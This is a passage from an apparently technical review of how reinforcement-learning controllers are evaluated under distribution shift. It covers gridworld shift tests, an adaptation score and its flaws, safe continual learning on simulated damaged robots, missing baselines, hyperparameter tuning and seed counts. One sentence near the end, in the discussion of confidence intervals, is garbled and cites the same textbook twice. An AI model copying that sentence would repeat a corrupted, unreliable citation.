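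The experiment shows that the ranking depends on which component changes, but not why. Outdated stored experience alone does not explain DQN's poor result here. After the change, that experience is full of views that no longer match the grid, but it was equally out of date once the obstacles began to move, and DQN did best in that test.

Several differences in the table may be noise. Wibowo and colleagues warn that scores vary substantially between runs in several conditions, and that several differences between methods are small by comparison. For instance, PPO's lead over DQN under changed policy implementation is only 0.021. The paper shows the spread as shading on a chart and prints only the averages, so readers can't easily check whether a particular difference is noise. The moving-obstacle gap of 0.45 is the largest in the table and the least likely to be due to chance across five runs.

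The runs without any change are essential for measuring the harm a shift does. PPO was still learning at episode 250, and it did better when nothing changed than when its view shifted. A before-and-after comparison would not show this harm, because PPO succeeded in 73% of episodes shortly before the shift and 76% afterwards. For DQN, the published averages over all 400 episodes imply a success rate of about 99% in the last 150 episodes without a change. Compared with that, its success rate was 55 percentage points lower with the shifted view and 19 points lower with the moving obstacles.

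The changed reward matters for safety because it cut the penalty for hitting an obstacle from the equivalent of 100,000 moves to the equivalent of ten. A program may therefore have adapted to the new rewards by hitting more obstacles, but the study reports no collision counts that would show whether this happened.

### Equal noise is not equal severity

The effect also depends on which component changes when the change occurs between training and use. Wibowo and colleagues re-analysed an experiment from Gu, Shi and colleagues' *Robust Gymnasium* (2025). *Robust Gymnasium* presents a benchmark of more than sixty tasks in which researchers can disturb a controller's observations, actions or environment. In the experiment, PPO learned without noise to control HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and earned a return (total reward) of 5,751. The experimenters then added random noise to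 either the observations or the actions.

| Noise during the test | Return at standard deviation 0.10 | Return at standard deviation 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| On observations | 901 (84% loss) | 616 (89% loss) |
| On actions | 3,790 (34% loss) | 3,072 (47% loss) |

Wibowo and colleagues point out that errors with equal standard deviations need not be equally strong changes, so it would be wrong to conclude that PPO is two and a half times as sensitive to bad sensors as to bad motors. HalfCheetah's observation consists of 17 numbers, including joint angles and speeds, and its action consists of six motor commands. An error of 0.10 in an angle measured in radians is almost six degrees, while the same error in a fast-changing speed may hardly matter. Neither is directly comparable to an error of 0.10 in a motor command.

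A fairer comparison would test errors as large as the hardware actually produces. If a robot's angle sensors are typically wrong by one degree and its motors by 5% of full power, testing those amounts would show which fault matters more on that robot. How often the disturbance occurs also matters. In another of Gu and colleagues' experiments, on a four-legged robot, noise every 50 steps lowered PPO's reward more than noise of the same strength every 100 steps.

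Noise on the reward had the opposite effect. Policies that trained with noisy rewards and ran without noise earned 6,812 and 6,351, which is 18% and 10% more than the baseline. These figures don't belong in the table because they compare differently trained policies, while the table shows how one trained policy performed when conditions got worse. Listing all three as "robustness to noise" would hide that difference.

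Rankings also reverse in RL-ViGen, a benchmark for visual changes in which simulated robot hands carry out tasks using camera images. Under the harder of two sets of colour changes, the method PIE-G succeeded 60% of the time and SGQN 32%. Under the harder camera changes, PIE-G succeeded 16% of the time and SGQN 51%. Wibowo and colleagues count the colours as part of the initial state and the camera's position as part of the observation. Someone who tested only colour changes would pick PIE-G, which would be the worse choice if the robot's camera later moved.

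### How the shift adaptation score works

The score begins by putting performance on a scale from 0 to 1. If $M_t$ is the performance measured at time $t$, and $M_{\text{low}}$ and $M_{\text{high}}$ are bounds that the experimenter chooses, then

$$Z_t = \frac{M_t - M_{\text{low}}}{M_{\text{high}} - M_{\text{low}}}.$$

For quantities that should be low, such as cost, the numerator becomes $M_{\text{high}} - M_t$. The gridworld study uses the success rate, so the bounds are 0 and 1.

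$Z_{\text{pre}}$ is the average performance over a window before the change, here 50 episodes. $Z_{\text{post}}$ is the average over a window of length $H_{\text{post}}$ after the change, here all 150 remaining episodes. $Z_{\min}$ is the lowest value in the later window, and $Z_{\text{end}}$ is the value at its end. The recovery gain $\Delta_{\text{rec}} = Z_{\text{end}} - Z_{\min}$ measures how much performance rises from its lowest point by the end of the window.

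The recovery time $T_{\text{rec}}$ is the time from the change until performance reaches a target after passing its lowest point. The study sets this target at 0.90. $T_{\text{rec}}$ is zero if performance never falls below its earlier average or never falls below the target. If performance falls below both and doesn't reach the target again within the 150-episode window, $T_{\text{rec}}$ is set to 150 episodes.

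The averages before and after the change are combined into

$$Z_{\text{final}} = Z_{\text{post}} + \frac{1 - Z_{\text{post}}}{2 - Z_{\text{post}}}\,\big(Z_{\text{pre}} - Z_{\text{post}}\big),$$

which moves the later average part of the way towards the earlier one. The shift adaptation score is then

$$\text{SAS} = \frac{\sqrt{Z_{\text{final}}\, Z_{\text{end}}}}{1 + \dfrac{T_{\text{rec}}}{H_{\text{post}}}\,(1 - \Delta_{\text{rec}})(1 - Z_{\text{end}})}.$$

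For DQN with moving obstacles, the published averages over five runs are $Z_{\text{final}} = 0.844$, $Z_{\text{end}} = 0.912$, $T_{\text{rec}} = 91.0$ and $\Delta_{\text{rec}} = 0.252$. The numerator is $\sqrt{0.844 \times 0.912} \approx 0.877$ and the denominator is $1 + 0.607 \times 0.748 \times 0.088 \approx 1.040$, which gives a score of about 0.844. The published score is 0.837 because the study computes a score for each run and then averages the five scores, which with this kind of formula gives a different result from computing one score from the averages. The difference is larger for PPO with the shifted view, where the averaged components give 0.784 and the published score is 0.733. Readers would need the values for each run to reproduce the scores exactly.

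The immediate impact of the change stands outside the score. It is the difference between the last value before the change and the first one after it,

$$\Delta_{\text{shift}} = Z_{t_{\text{shift}}+1} - Z_{t_{\text{shift}}},$$

and it should show how well the controller copes before it has learned anything from the new conditions.

### What the score can miss

The immediate impact is almost uninformative in the gridworld. Each point on the success curve is a moving average over the preceding 50 episodes, so a single episode can change it by at most 1/50, or 0.02. All fifteen published values lie between −0.020 and 0.004. DQN's −0.020 under changed starting positions is the largest drop the smoothing allows, and it means that the first episode after the change failed in all five runs.

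Smoothing also delays measured recovery. Suppose a controller that had always succeeded fails in the first ten episodes after the change and never again. The moving average falls to 0.80 and stays there until those failures start to leave the 50-episode window. It returns to 0.90 in episode 55, so the measured recovery time is 55 episodes, even though the controller stopped failing after ten.

Counting unrecovered runs as 150 episodes makes the average recovery time hard to interpret. Five of the fifteen published averages are exactly 30, 60 or 90 episodes, as they would be if one, two or three of the five runs never recovered and the others needed no recovery. PPO's average of 30.0 under changed policy implementation, the shortest in the study, may therefore come from four runs that needed no recovery and one that never recovered. Reporting how many runs recovered, and giving recovery times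 for those runs only, would be clearer.

The result also depends on three choices by the experimenter:

- Bounds: Wibowo and colleagues give the example of a return of −100, which becomes 0.90 with bounds of −1,000 and 0. With bounds of −200 and 0, the same return becomes 0.50.
- Windows: Under changed policy implementation, DQN hardly suffered at first and declined later. A window that closed early would have missed the decline.
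- Target: PPO succeeded in 73% of episodes before the change, so to reach 0.90 it had to do considerably better than before. DQN, at 96%, could count as recovered while still doing worse than before.

Other researchers define recovery differently. *Tracking Drift* (2026), which tests a way of adjusting how much a program explores, measures the time until performance returns to its level before the change, as a share of all training steps. Under that definition, PPO would need to reach only 73%. However, the share depends on the length of training, so a recovery that takes 10,000 steps is 10% of a 100,000-step run but 1% of a million-step run. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) surveys models that adapt by taking recent experience as input while their parameters stay fixed. It sets the target as a fraction of what an oracle policy would achieve,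 which is fair to all methods but requires knowing the best achievable performance under the new conditions. Because these targets differ, a recovery time can't be compared with others unless its target is reported.

The score can also favour the controller whose performance fell more. For example, two controllers might both succeed in half of all episodes after a change and never improve, when one had succeeded every time before the change and the other 60% of the time. The first would score 0.385 and the second 0.344, although the first's success rate fell by 50 percentage points and the second's by only 10. Good performance before the change raises the score, which may be reasonable in a measure of overall quality but is odd in a measure of adaptation.

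For safety-critical systems, the most serious limitation is that the study's score measures only whether the program completes its task. A car that reached its destination on every trip would score a perfect 1, even if it scraped a barrier on each of the first ten trips after the road froze.

If safety were fed into the formula instead, a short burst of violations would barely change the score. Let $Z_t$, unsmoothed, be 1 for an episode without a violation and 0 otherwise, and suppose that a controller with no earlier violations violates its constraint in the first ten episodes after the change and in none of the following 140. Then $Z_{\text{post}} = 140/150 \approx 0.933$ and $Z_{\text{final}} \approx 0.938$. Because $Z_{\text{end}} = 1$, the penalty for slow recovery disappears, and the score is $\sqrt{0.938} \approx 0.97$. Violation counts in short windows after each change, like those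 in Tomashevskiy's ASASC-NS study, are better suited to finding such a burst.

The score is still useful despite these problems. Wibowo and colleagues recommend publishing it with its components and with results from runs without a change, as they do themselves. Readers can discover most of the problems from this additional information.

### The missing safety cost

The five components describe observations, actions, movements and rewards, but not costs. A new speed limit changes which behaviour counts as a violation without changing the car or the road. Coursey and colleagues define a task so that the costs and cost limits can change along with everything else.

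The omission matters in practice. In a safe RL study, one of the eleven that Wibowo and colleagues classify, the experimenters moved between 2 and 10 of the 15 unsafe cells in a grid after the program's initial training. Wibowo and colleagues classify this as a change of initial state because the layout is fixed when an episode begins. The label is consistent with their taxonomy, but readers who saw only "initial state" would not guess that the unsafe cells had moved. A program can also receive an incorrect safety cost when the dangers have not moved. Gu and colleagues tested this by adding noise to the cost that a simulated walking robot received during training, and found that one of two safe RL methods degraded much faster than the other.

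A natural fix is to add a factor $p(c \mid s, a, s')$ for the cost $c$ and to state the cost limit separately. A study would then report any change in the cost or the limit.

### Speed, recurrence and magnitude

Regime and component also don't specify how a change unfolds over time. In the gridworld, every change is sudden and permanent. According to *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026), most earlier work on continual RL likewise uses separate tasks with abrupt switches between them. In that study, a hidden variable instead drifts gradually, for instance along a noisy sine wave, so that earlier conditions return. Brake wear, by contrast, is gradual but doesn't reverse by itself.

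These patterns call for different abilities. Run and Ding point out that a program that uses only recent experience can do very well when conditions drift one way, while a program that keeps all its experience can do very well when old conditions return. Either could look better in a test with only one of these patterns. A controller that handles its second winter well may have adapted quickly or remembered the first, so a study needs to state whether conditions recurred for readers to consider both explanations.

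Gradual change also undermines some of the measurements. Recovery time and windowed violation counts start from the moment of the change, and a slow drift has no such moment. Run and Ding recommend dynamic regret, which is how far the controller falls short of the best policy for the conditions at each step, summed over the whole period. For safety, the simplest equivalent is to plot the violation rate against the drifting quantity, such as brake pad thickness.

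When changes occur at random, reporting their average frequency isn't enough, because the actual number differs from run to run. *Space-sampled Value Decay* (2026) includes a simulated lunar lander with an expected eight changes in a million steps. If each step has the same small chance of a change, the standard deviation is about 2.8, so one run could easily have five changes and another eleven. The study publishes files with the exact time step of every change, so readers can check whether a bad run had unusually many. Tomashevskiy also varied how often traffic switched and found that the protected controller's advantage over the plain one changed with the switching frequency.

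Magnitude needs a unit. For simulations with known probabilities, Keplinger, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *NS-Gym*, a toolkit for building changing environments, offer the largest difference in any transition probability:

$$\max_{s,a,s'} \big| P_1(s' \mid s, a) - P_0(s' \mid s, a) \big|,$$

where $P_0$ and $P_1$ are the probabilities before and after the change. In their frozen-lake task, a program crosses slippery ice to a goal and at first moves in its intended direction with probability 0.7. Lowering this to 0.6 is a change of magnitude 0.1, and so is raising it to 0.8. Yet a DQN variant called double DQN (DDQN) reached the goal 66% of the time on the more slippery ice and 91% of the time on the less slippery ice. Direction therefore has to accompany magnitude.

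The sum of these differences over time, plus changes in reward, is what Run and Ding call a variation budget. One drop from 0.7 to 0.4 and three drops of 0.1 both use a budget of 0.3, but the smaller drops leave the controller time to adapt between them, so the budget can't replace a description of how fast conditions change. On real equipment nobody knows the transition probabilities, so papers have to report physical quantities instead, such as tyre friction before and after the change or the added load in kilograms. Readers can compare these with the conditions the system is meant to handle, which for an automated vehicle are its operational design domain.

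### Whether the controller is told

NS-Gym, by Keplinger and colleagues, has separate settings for when a parameter changes (the schedule), how it changes (the update rule), and what the controller is told about the change. With basic notification, the controller receives a flag when a parameter has changed, and with detailed notification it also receives the size of the change. A controller that plans ahead can also request a model of the environment, but the model is up to date only if detailed notification is on. Otherwise it describes the original conditions.

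In one test, a cart balances a pole whose mass starts at 0.1 and grows by 0.1 after every step. The reward is 1 for each step the pole stays up, and episodes last at most 2,500 steps.

| Method | How it chooses actions | Told | Not told |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCTS | tries out many action sequences in a model | 702.7 | 149.0 |
| PA-MCTS | mixes this search with an old learned policy (weight 0.25) | 1,392.2 | 109.4 |
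| AlphaZero | guides the search with a trained neural network | 203.7 | 251.5 |
| DDQN | uses a trained neural network without search | 100.8 | 96.0 |

Without notification, MCTS (Monte Carlo tree search) plans for a pole of the original mass, even though the real pole is 150 times as heavy by step 149. With notification, it plans for the correct mass and keeps the pole up almost five times as long. AlphaZero scores highest without notification, but it does somewhat worse with notification, and PA-MCTS then scores highest by a wide margin.

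Here, a controller that is told about the change receives the exact current mass after every step. A real system would need a monitor to detect the change and a way to estimate its size, and either can be late or wrong. Keplinger and colleagues include both in their general scheme. A study that supplies the exact value from the simulator can legitimately measure how well a controller uses perfect information, but its results don't belong in the same ranking as those of a controller that had to detect and estimate the change on its own.

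Some changes don't show in a controller's observations until it takes certain actions. Wibowo and colleagues describe a robot that starts on the left with probability 0.7 and has a camera that shows the correct side. Later it starts on the left with probability 0.3, and the camera image is mirrored. The robot still observes "left" 70% of the time, so its observations look unchanged until it moves and the image shifts in the wrong direction. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (2026) studies a harder case, in which a component changes but everything the system does under its current policy looks normal. For example, a car with a failed emergency brake drives normally until it needs that brake. Only a deliberate test would reveal the fault before then, so a study of such changes should state whether the controller was allowed to run one.

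With these additions, the gridworld's moving obstacles and the growing pole can be specified side by side.

| | Moving obstacles | Growing pole |
|---|---|---|
| Regime | during operation, with continued learning | training under fixed conditions, then change throughout each test |
| Component | transition dynamics | transition dynamics |
| Physical change | ten obstacles start to move | the pole gets heavier |
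| Timing | once, after episode 250 of 400 | after every step |
| Speed | sudden | steady |
| Recurrence | none | the same growth in every episode |
| Magnitude | from zero to one cell per step | 0.1 per step, from a starting mass of 0.1 |
| Notification | none described; nearby obstacles are visible | tested with and without |
| Costs and limits | none defined | none defined |

The five-component taxonomy would classify both as "changed dynamics", though they have little else in common. In one, a program has 150 episodes to learn about a single lasting change. In the other, the system changes at every step, so if a controller's information isn't updated, it becomes more outdated the longer the controller succeeds.

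## Baselines and repeated runs in a study of damaged robots

To judge whether a controller handled a change well, readers need a full description of the change, the results of other controllers under the same change, and the variation in results across repeated training runs. Coursey and colleagues defined the problem of staying safe across a sequence of changing tasks and tested eight methods on three simulated robots. They published enough detail for readers to check several of their conclusions.

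### Three robots and eight methods

The first robot is a two-legged "cheetah" that earns reward for running forward and incurs a cost of 1 on every step above 3.21 metres per second. Its condition changes after each million steps, in this order: intact, back leg missing, intact, front leg missing, back leg missing, intact, front leg missing, intact. The second is a four-legged "ant" with a limit of 2.62 metres per second. It follows the same sequence but loses both front legs or both back legs.

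The third is a robot arm that turns off a faucet, pushes a button and closes a drawer. It trains on each task for two million steps, then repeats all three. A coffee mug stands between the arm and its goal, and the cost at each step is the mug's tilt in degrees, up to 90 when the mug lies flat.

| Method | How it treats cost and earlier tasks |
|---|---|
| PPO | ignores both |
| CPO | limits expected cost at each policy update |
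| PPO-Lag | adjusts a penalty on cost gradually |
| CPPO-PID | adjusts the penalty by a feedback rule |
| PPO+EWC | protects network weights that mattered on earlier tasks |
| Experience replay | trains on an even mix of stored and new experience |
| Safe EWC | PPO+EWC, with five times the cost subtracted from the reward |
| CF-EWC | PPO+EWC, with less protection for weights linked to costly actions |

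EWC (elastic weight consolidation) makes it expensive for a neural network to change weights that earlier tasks relied on. It adds this term to the quantity that training minimises:

$$\sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2}\, F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2,$$

where $\theta_i$ is a weight, $\theta_i^*$ is its value at the end of an earlier task, $F_i$ estimates how much it mattered there, and $\lambda$ sets the overall strength. Safe EWC and CF-EWC are Coursey and colleagues' own proposals.

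EWC saves the weights whenever a task ends, so it depends on the study's assumption that the controller knows when each change happens. Coursey and colleagues argue that without this assumption, they would partly be testing a change detector.

### Reward, forgetting and cost

The final reward is the average over the last 20 episodes on a task. Forgetting compares it with the first 20 episodes when the task comes back:

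$$\text{forgetting} = r_{\text{final}} - r_{\text{return}}.$$

Normalised forgetting is the average of these differences divided by how much the reward rose during learning. A value of 0.25 means the robot lost a quarter of the reward it had gained, and a negative value means it performed better when it returned to a task than when it left it. The total cost is the sum of the costs recorded during training on a task, divided by the number of visits to that task. The table gives averages over three body conditions and five seeds.

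| Method | Cheetah: reward | Forgetting | Cost | Ant: reward | Forgetting | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.242 | 7,368 | 3,282 | 0.022 | 9,181 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 0.588 | 496 | 2,709 | 0.303 | 886 |
| PPO-Lag | 1,554 | 0.284 | 831 | 2,676 | 0.001 | 1,010 |
| CPPO-PID | 1,488 | 0.242 | 577 | 2,689 | 0.013 | 801 |
| PPO+EWC | 2,037 | 0.242 | 6,423 | 3,645 | 0.008 | 11,062 |
| Experience replay | 505 | 0.173 | 667 | ran out of memory | – | – |
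| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.180 | 393 | 2,690 | 0.051 | 312 |
| CF-EWC | 2,067 | 0.221 | 6,294 | 3,740 | 0.006 | 11,209 |

Safe EWC has the lowest average cost on both robots. PPO, PPO+EWC and CF-EWC earn clearly more reward, but at 16 to 36 times the cost, and on the cheetah some of that reward could be earned only by breaking the speed limit. The cheetah's reward per step is its speed minus a small penalty for effort, so a cheetah that never exceeds the limit of 3.21 metres per second can earn at most about 3,210 in an episode of 1,000 steps. With an intact body, PPO earned 3,892 and Safe EWC 2,450, which is 63% of PPO's reward but 76% of the most a cheetah could earn within the limit.

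The cost totals are harder to interpret. PPO's total for the intact cheetah is 20,007 per visit, which seems too low to be a count of steps over the speed limit, since it is only 2% of a million steps. A reward of 3,892 implies an average speed of at least 3.9 metres per second, so by the end of training the robot must have been over the limit much of the time. The totals may be sums of episode averages that the software logged at intervals. Readers can still use them to rank the methods, but can't convert them into violations per hour.

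### Low cost from robots that cannot do the task

On the arm, Coursey and colleagues use the success rate instead of the reward.

| Method | Success rate | Normalised forgetting | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.89 | 0.440 | 112,210 ± 245,724 |
| CPO | 0.85 | 0.560 | 68,818 ± 92,071 |
| PPO-Lag | 0.12 | 0.025 | 55,758 ± 97,359 |
| CPPO-PID | 0.01 | −0.618 | 18,057 ± 20,716 |
| PPO+EWC | 0.88 | 0.366 | 130,253 ± 207,225 |
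| Safe EWC | 0.14 | 0.070 | 25,014 ± 23,110 |
| CF-EWC | 0.79 | 0.510 | 126,259 ± 251,985 |

CPPO-PID has the lowest cost but succeeds only 1% of the time. Experience replay on the cheetah also combines low cost with poor performance. Its cost is 9% of PPO's, but with an intact body it earned a reward of 883, less than a quarter of PPO's. Coursey and colleagues attribute the low cost largely to slow learning, and a slow robot stays under a speed limit even if it has learned nothing about safety.

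The settings may have caused some of the failures on the arm. Coursey and colleagues kept the cheetah's cost limit of 25 because they thought tilting the mug 25 degrees should be harmless. But these methods apply the limit to accumulated cost, so a single step at 25 degrees can reach it. Safe EWC has a related problem because it subtracts five times the cost from the reward on all three robots. For the cheetah, speeding then lowers the net reward unless it exceeds the speed limit by at least 5 metres per second. For the arm, a mug lying flat reduces the reward by 450 on every step. Safe EWC's 14% success rate may therefore be due more to the size of the penalty than to a fundamental conflict between safety and memory.

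CPPO-PID also has by far the best forgetting score on the arm, at −0.618. Its average success rate changed by at most one percentage point on each task, but dividing that change by a learning gain of almost zero produced a large number. A study should leave the normalised score blank when a robot has learned almost nothing.

Averaging causes a different problem on the ant. PPO's reward was 602 lower when the ant lost its front legs for the second time, but 211 higher when the intact body came back and 148 higher when the back legs went missing again. These changes nearly cancel out in the average, so PPO's score of 0.022 looks like almost perfect memory. Papers have to report results for each condition alongside the average.

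None of these scores measure whether a controller forgets safe behaviour. Coursey and colleagues plot the arm's cost around a task change and find that CPO's cost jumps when the button task first begins and again when it returns, even though the mug and its cost rule stay the same throughout. The same subtraction would measure this forgetting if it took the average cost of the first 20 episodes after a task returns, minus the average cost of the last 20 episodes of the previous visit. For a safety-critical system, this number matters more than the equivalent number for reward.

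### Disagreement between runs or between tasks

According to the caption of the arm table, PPO's cost of 112,210 ± 245,724 is a mean and standard deviation across five seeds and all tasks. Readers can't tell from this figure alone whether repeated runs varied widely or one task had a much higher cost than the others. The costs by task in Coursey and colleagues' appendix show that both were true.

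| Task | PPO's cost over five seeds |
|---|---|
| Faucet | 289,831 ± 362,416 |
| Button | 4,296 ± 6,958 |
| Drawer | 42,504 ± 41,155 |

The overall variance is the average variance within tasks plus the variance of the task averages:

$$245{,}724^2 \approx \underbrace{4.44 \times 10^{10}}_{\text{between seeds}} + \underbrace{1.60 \times 10^{10}}_{\text{between tasks}}.$$

Seeds account for about 73% of it, so PPO's cost would be very uncertain even on the faucet task alone.

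The cheetah and ant results have nearly the same caption as the arm's, but their ± is the average of the three tasks' separate standard deviations. For example, PPO's reward on the cheetah has deviations of 583, 284 and 811, and the published figure is their average, 559. Unlike the arm's ±, this average leaves out differences between tasks. It would be clearer to average each run over its tasks first, then report the standard deviation of those five averages.

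The results by task also weaken Coursey and colleagues' claim that CPO succeeds about as often as PPO at roughly half the cost. CPO's advantage comes entirely from the faucet, where its cost was 106,108 ± 39,016. On the button and the drawer, its cost was about twice PPO's. With only five runs of each method, the faucet gap of 184,000 is no larger than its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

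Sometimes the spread shows that one run accounted for most of the total. Experience replay's cost with the intact cheetah was 1,871 ± 3,454. For five values that can't be negative, the standard deviation is at most twice the mean, and it reaches that limit only if a single run accounts for the entire total. These figures are close to the limit. They fit one run with a cost of about 8,800 and four with about 145 each, which is very different from five runs near 1,900.

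### The baselines that are missing

A baseline is useful because it rules out some other explanation of a result. Studies of controllers under change need at least five.

| Baseline | Explanation it can rule out | In this study |
|---|---|---|
| Controller that stops learning before the change | The change was harmless, or adapting did more harm than good | absent |
| Retraining from scratch after each change | Earlier experience gave no head start | absent |
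| Fixed robust or classical adaptive controller | The problem never needed a learned controller | discussed but not run |
| Cautious policy that does very little | Low cost came from inactivity | absent |
| Oracle told of each change, with a controller trained for it | The new conditions made good results impossible | absent |

The cautious policy needs no training. An ant that stands still earns a reward of 1 per step for staying upright, or about 1,000 per episode, and incurs no safety penalty. Safe EWC's reward of 2,690 is therefore about 1,700 higher than a motionless ant's. A motionless arm would never tip the mug, and its success rate would be one percentage point below CPPO-PID's.

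The EWC methods receive the time of each change, which is part of the information an oracle would have. A true oracle would also switch to a controller trained to convergence on the current body under the same limit. The gap between the oracle and Safe EWC would show how much improvement is still possible. To measure how much knowing the change times helps, the study would also need a version of Safe EWC that detects the changes itself.

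A run without any change is a useful addition, as the gridworld study of five kinds of shift showed. *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance* (Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues, 2024) describes running a trained program twice from the same seed, once with the shift and once without. In a deterministic simulator, the two runs are identical until the shift, so the shift must have caused any later difference. The paper tests this on Atari games and multi-agent tasks, with ten seeds by default. Its protocol ranks programs by how much return they lose because of the shift. Used alone, this ranking would favour the ant that stands still, because it has little return to lose.

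Another missing baseline is PPO with a cost penalty but no EWC. Safe EWC combines all three, and Coursey and colleagues add EWC to PPO first, then the penalty. Adding EWC lowered the cheetah's cost only from 7,368 to 6,423, raised the ant's cost, and left the cheetah's normalised forgetting unchanged at 0.242. Adding the penalty then cut the cheetah's cost to 393. PPO with the penalty alone might do as well as Safe EWC, and Tomilin and colleagues include that method in CRAX as PPOCost.

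Coursey and colleagues also tried moving the penalty from the reward to the training loss. The cost was 6,422.6 ± 3,476.4, and they suggest that the penalty was too weak in that position. But every figure for this variant matches plain PPO+EWC to the last digit, as one would expect if the penalty had no effect. Training changes the weights according to how the loss depends on them, and a recorded cost added to the loss is a constant, so it wouldn't affect the updates. A copying error would also explain the match. Either way, the result doesn't show how well a working penalty in the loss would do.

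### Classical controllers on the same task

Coursey and colleagues leave out adaptive control, the traditional way to control machines that change, for two reasons. They say that its older forms need a known model structure, and that newer, data-driven forms typically have to relearn when old conditions return. An experiment could test both claims.

The software *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) lets experimenters compare classical and learned controllers under identical conditions. It simulates a pole on a cart and a four-rotor aircraft that moves in one or two dimensions. Experimenters can set constraints, alter masses and lengths, and disturb commands or measurements.

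One of the controllers Yuan and colleagues tested, GP-MPC, uses a model of the machine to plan a short sequence of commands, carries out the first and plans again. It corrects the model from data and becomes more cautious where the corrections are uncertain. Yuan and colleagues gave it a model whose parameters were 150% too high. Even so, PPO and a second RL method, SAC, needed about 1,000 seconds of simulated practice to perform as well as GP-MPC did before any learning. GP-MPC then reached its best performance with at most a tenth of the data that PPO and SAC used.

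Yuan and colleagues attribute this largely to GP-MPC starting with a reasonable model. The test therefore compares each method together with its prior knowledge, so a study has to state what each controller knew. According to Schoellig and colleagues, model-free RL needs little beyond a reward and a definition of states and actions, but has no built-in guarantees. Methods like GP-MPC need assumptions about the machine and its noise, which let them satisfy constraints with a stated probability.

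The controllers' ranking again depended on what changed. When the pole's length differed from what was expected, GP-MPC and LQR (a classical design based on a simplified linear model) seemed to degrade less than model-free RL. They did not have this advantage when noise was added to the commands. An RL method trained against disturbed commands handled that noise well but was less robust to a different pole length.

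These results don't show which controller would perform best on the cheetah. A good model of an intact cheetah becomes wrong when it loses a leg, and a planner that relied on that model might do worse than PPO. Finding out would require including such a planner in the comparison.

### Tuning changes the ranking

Every RL method has settings, such as the size of its neural network, that someone has to choose before training. Coursey and colleagues searched for these settings automatically, with 50 trials for each method they tuned. On the cheetah, each PPO trial lasted 500,000 steps, for a total of 25 million, three times the length of a complete run.

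The researchers tuned on short substitute tasks, partly because tuning on the full sequence would have taken too long and partly because designers of a real robot can't know all its future conditions. The second reason is a good one, but the methods were not tuned equally. The safe RL methods were tuned on only the first task, while PPO+EWC was tuned on a sequence with a change and a return. Safe EWC and CF-EWC used PPO+EWC's settings. Experience replay used PPO's, so its poor result may partly reflect settings that were not chosen for it.

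*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) showed how badly this can distort a comparison. On an earlier version of the cheetah task, PPO scored 2,201 with a small policy network and −1,180 with a larger one. TRPO, the method that GUARD uses as its yardstick, scored 1,939 and 1,791, so PPO beat it only with the small network. Scores also depended on the software, with three implementations of TRPO scoring 1,939, 834 and 205 at the same settings.

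The problem persists in newer work. In CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues lowered PPO's limit on policy change per update from 0.3 to 0.1. On a task where a robot pushes a block, three safe RL methods then went from earning between 25 and 34 to earning about 81, overtaking FOCOPS.

Giving every method the same number of trials is a sensible minimum, but it doesn't show how much a method depends on tuning. Jordan, Chandak and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, give the extreme example of a method that treats every parameter of its policy as a setting. All the learning would happen during tuning, and the reported runs would look perfect. They propose that each method come with a rule for choosing its own settings, even if the rule only picks them at random from a stated range. Every run then includes the choice of settings, so the spread between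 runs includes the luck in that choice.

Safety is another reason to report tuning. A cheetah that spends 25 million steps on tuning trials may break its speed limit many times before the official run begins, and the total cost includes none of those violations. They are harmless in a simulator, but on a real machine, a method that works without tuning could be much safer than one with a slightly better final score.

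### How many seeds are enough

Henderson and colleagues trained TRPO on the cheetah ten times, changing only the seed, then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves differed so much that a reader using a standard test would have concluded they came from different methods ($p = 0.0016$). Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and some splits will always produce larger differences than others, so this result shows that comparisons based on five seeds can be misleading, but not how often they are.

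The "±" after an average can mean several things. The standard deviation $s$ describes how much individual runs differ. The standard error, $s/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ runs, describes the uncertainty of the average. A 95% confidence interval is wider than the standard error, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 textbook treatment, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), gives it as

$$\bar X \pm t_{n-1,\,0.975}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}.$$

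With five runs, $t$ is 2.78. *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) uses 1.96 instead, which is accurate for large samples but makes the interval for five runs 29% too narrow. With the intact cheetah, PPO+EWC earned 3,599 ± 1,149. The correct interval runs from about 2,000 to 5,200, and the narrower one from about 2,500 to 4,700. (The published deviations divide by the number of runs, so $s$ is about 12% larger than the figure after the ±.)

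Extra test episodes only measure the same trained policies more precisely, so they don't replace extra training seeds. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) is clear about this limit, stating that its standard deviations are across 100 test episodes and that eight seeds are too few to estimate the variation between training runs.

Tomilin and colleagues trained every CRAX method 20 times on the easiest level to measure how quickly extra seeds narrow the 95% interval. On average, the interval extended about 90% of the mean to either side with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. Further seeds narrowed it only slowly, and the hardest tasks still had intervals of about 30% at 20 seeds. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree, so a narrow interval from very few runs can be luck.

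The number of seeds a study needs depends on the difference it is looking for. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\Delta$ between two methods at the usual 5% significance level, each method needs about

$$n \approx 15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

seeds, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026) works this out for success rates with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A difference of 5 points takes 16 seeds per method, and a difference of 2 points takes 99. Halving the difference quadruples the number of seeds.

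Five seeds are plenty to show that Safe EWC has the lowest cost on the damaged ant, but far too few to show it on the damaged cheetah. On the ant, Safe EWC's cost was 312 ± 66 and the next-best method, CPPO-PID, had a cost of 801 ± 83, a gap of about nine times its standard error. On the cheetah, Safe EWC also had the lowest cost, at 393 ± 452 compared with CPO's 496 ± 110, but confirming a gap of that size would take roughly 80 to 200 seeds per method. The range is wide because the published figures don't show whether runs with high costs on one body also had high costs on the others.

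Eight methods form 28 possible pairs. If all eight were equally good, testing every pair at the 5% level would still produce one or two "significant" differences on average. Researchers can correct for the number of tests, or specify the comparison that matters before running the experiment.

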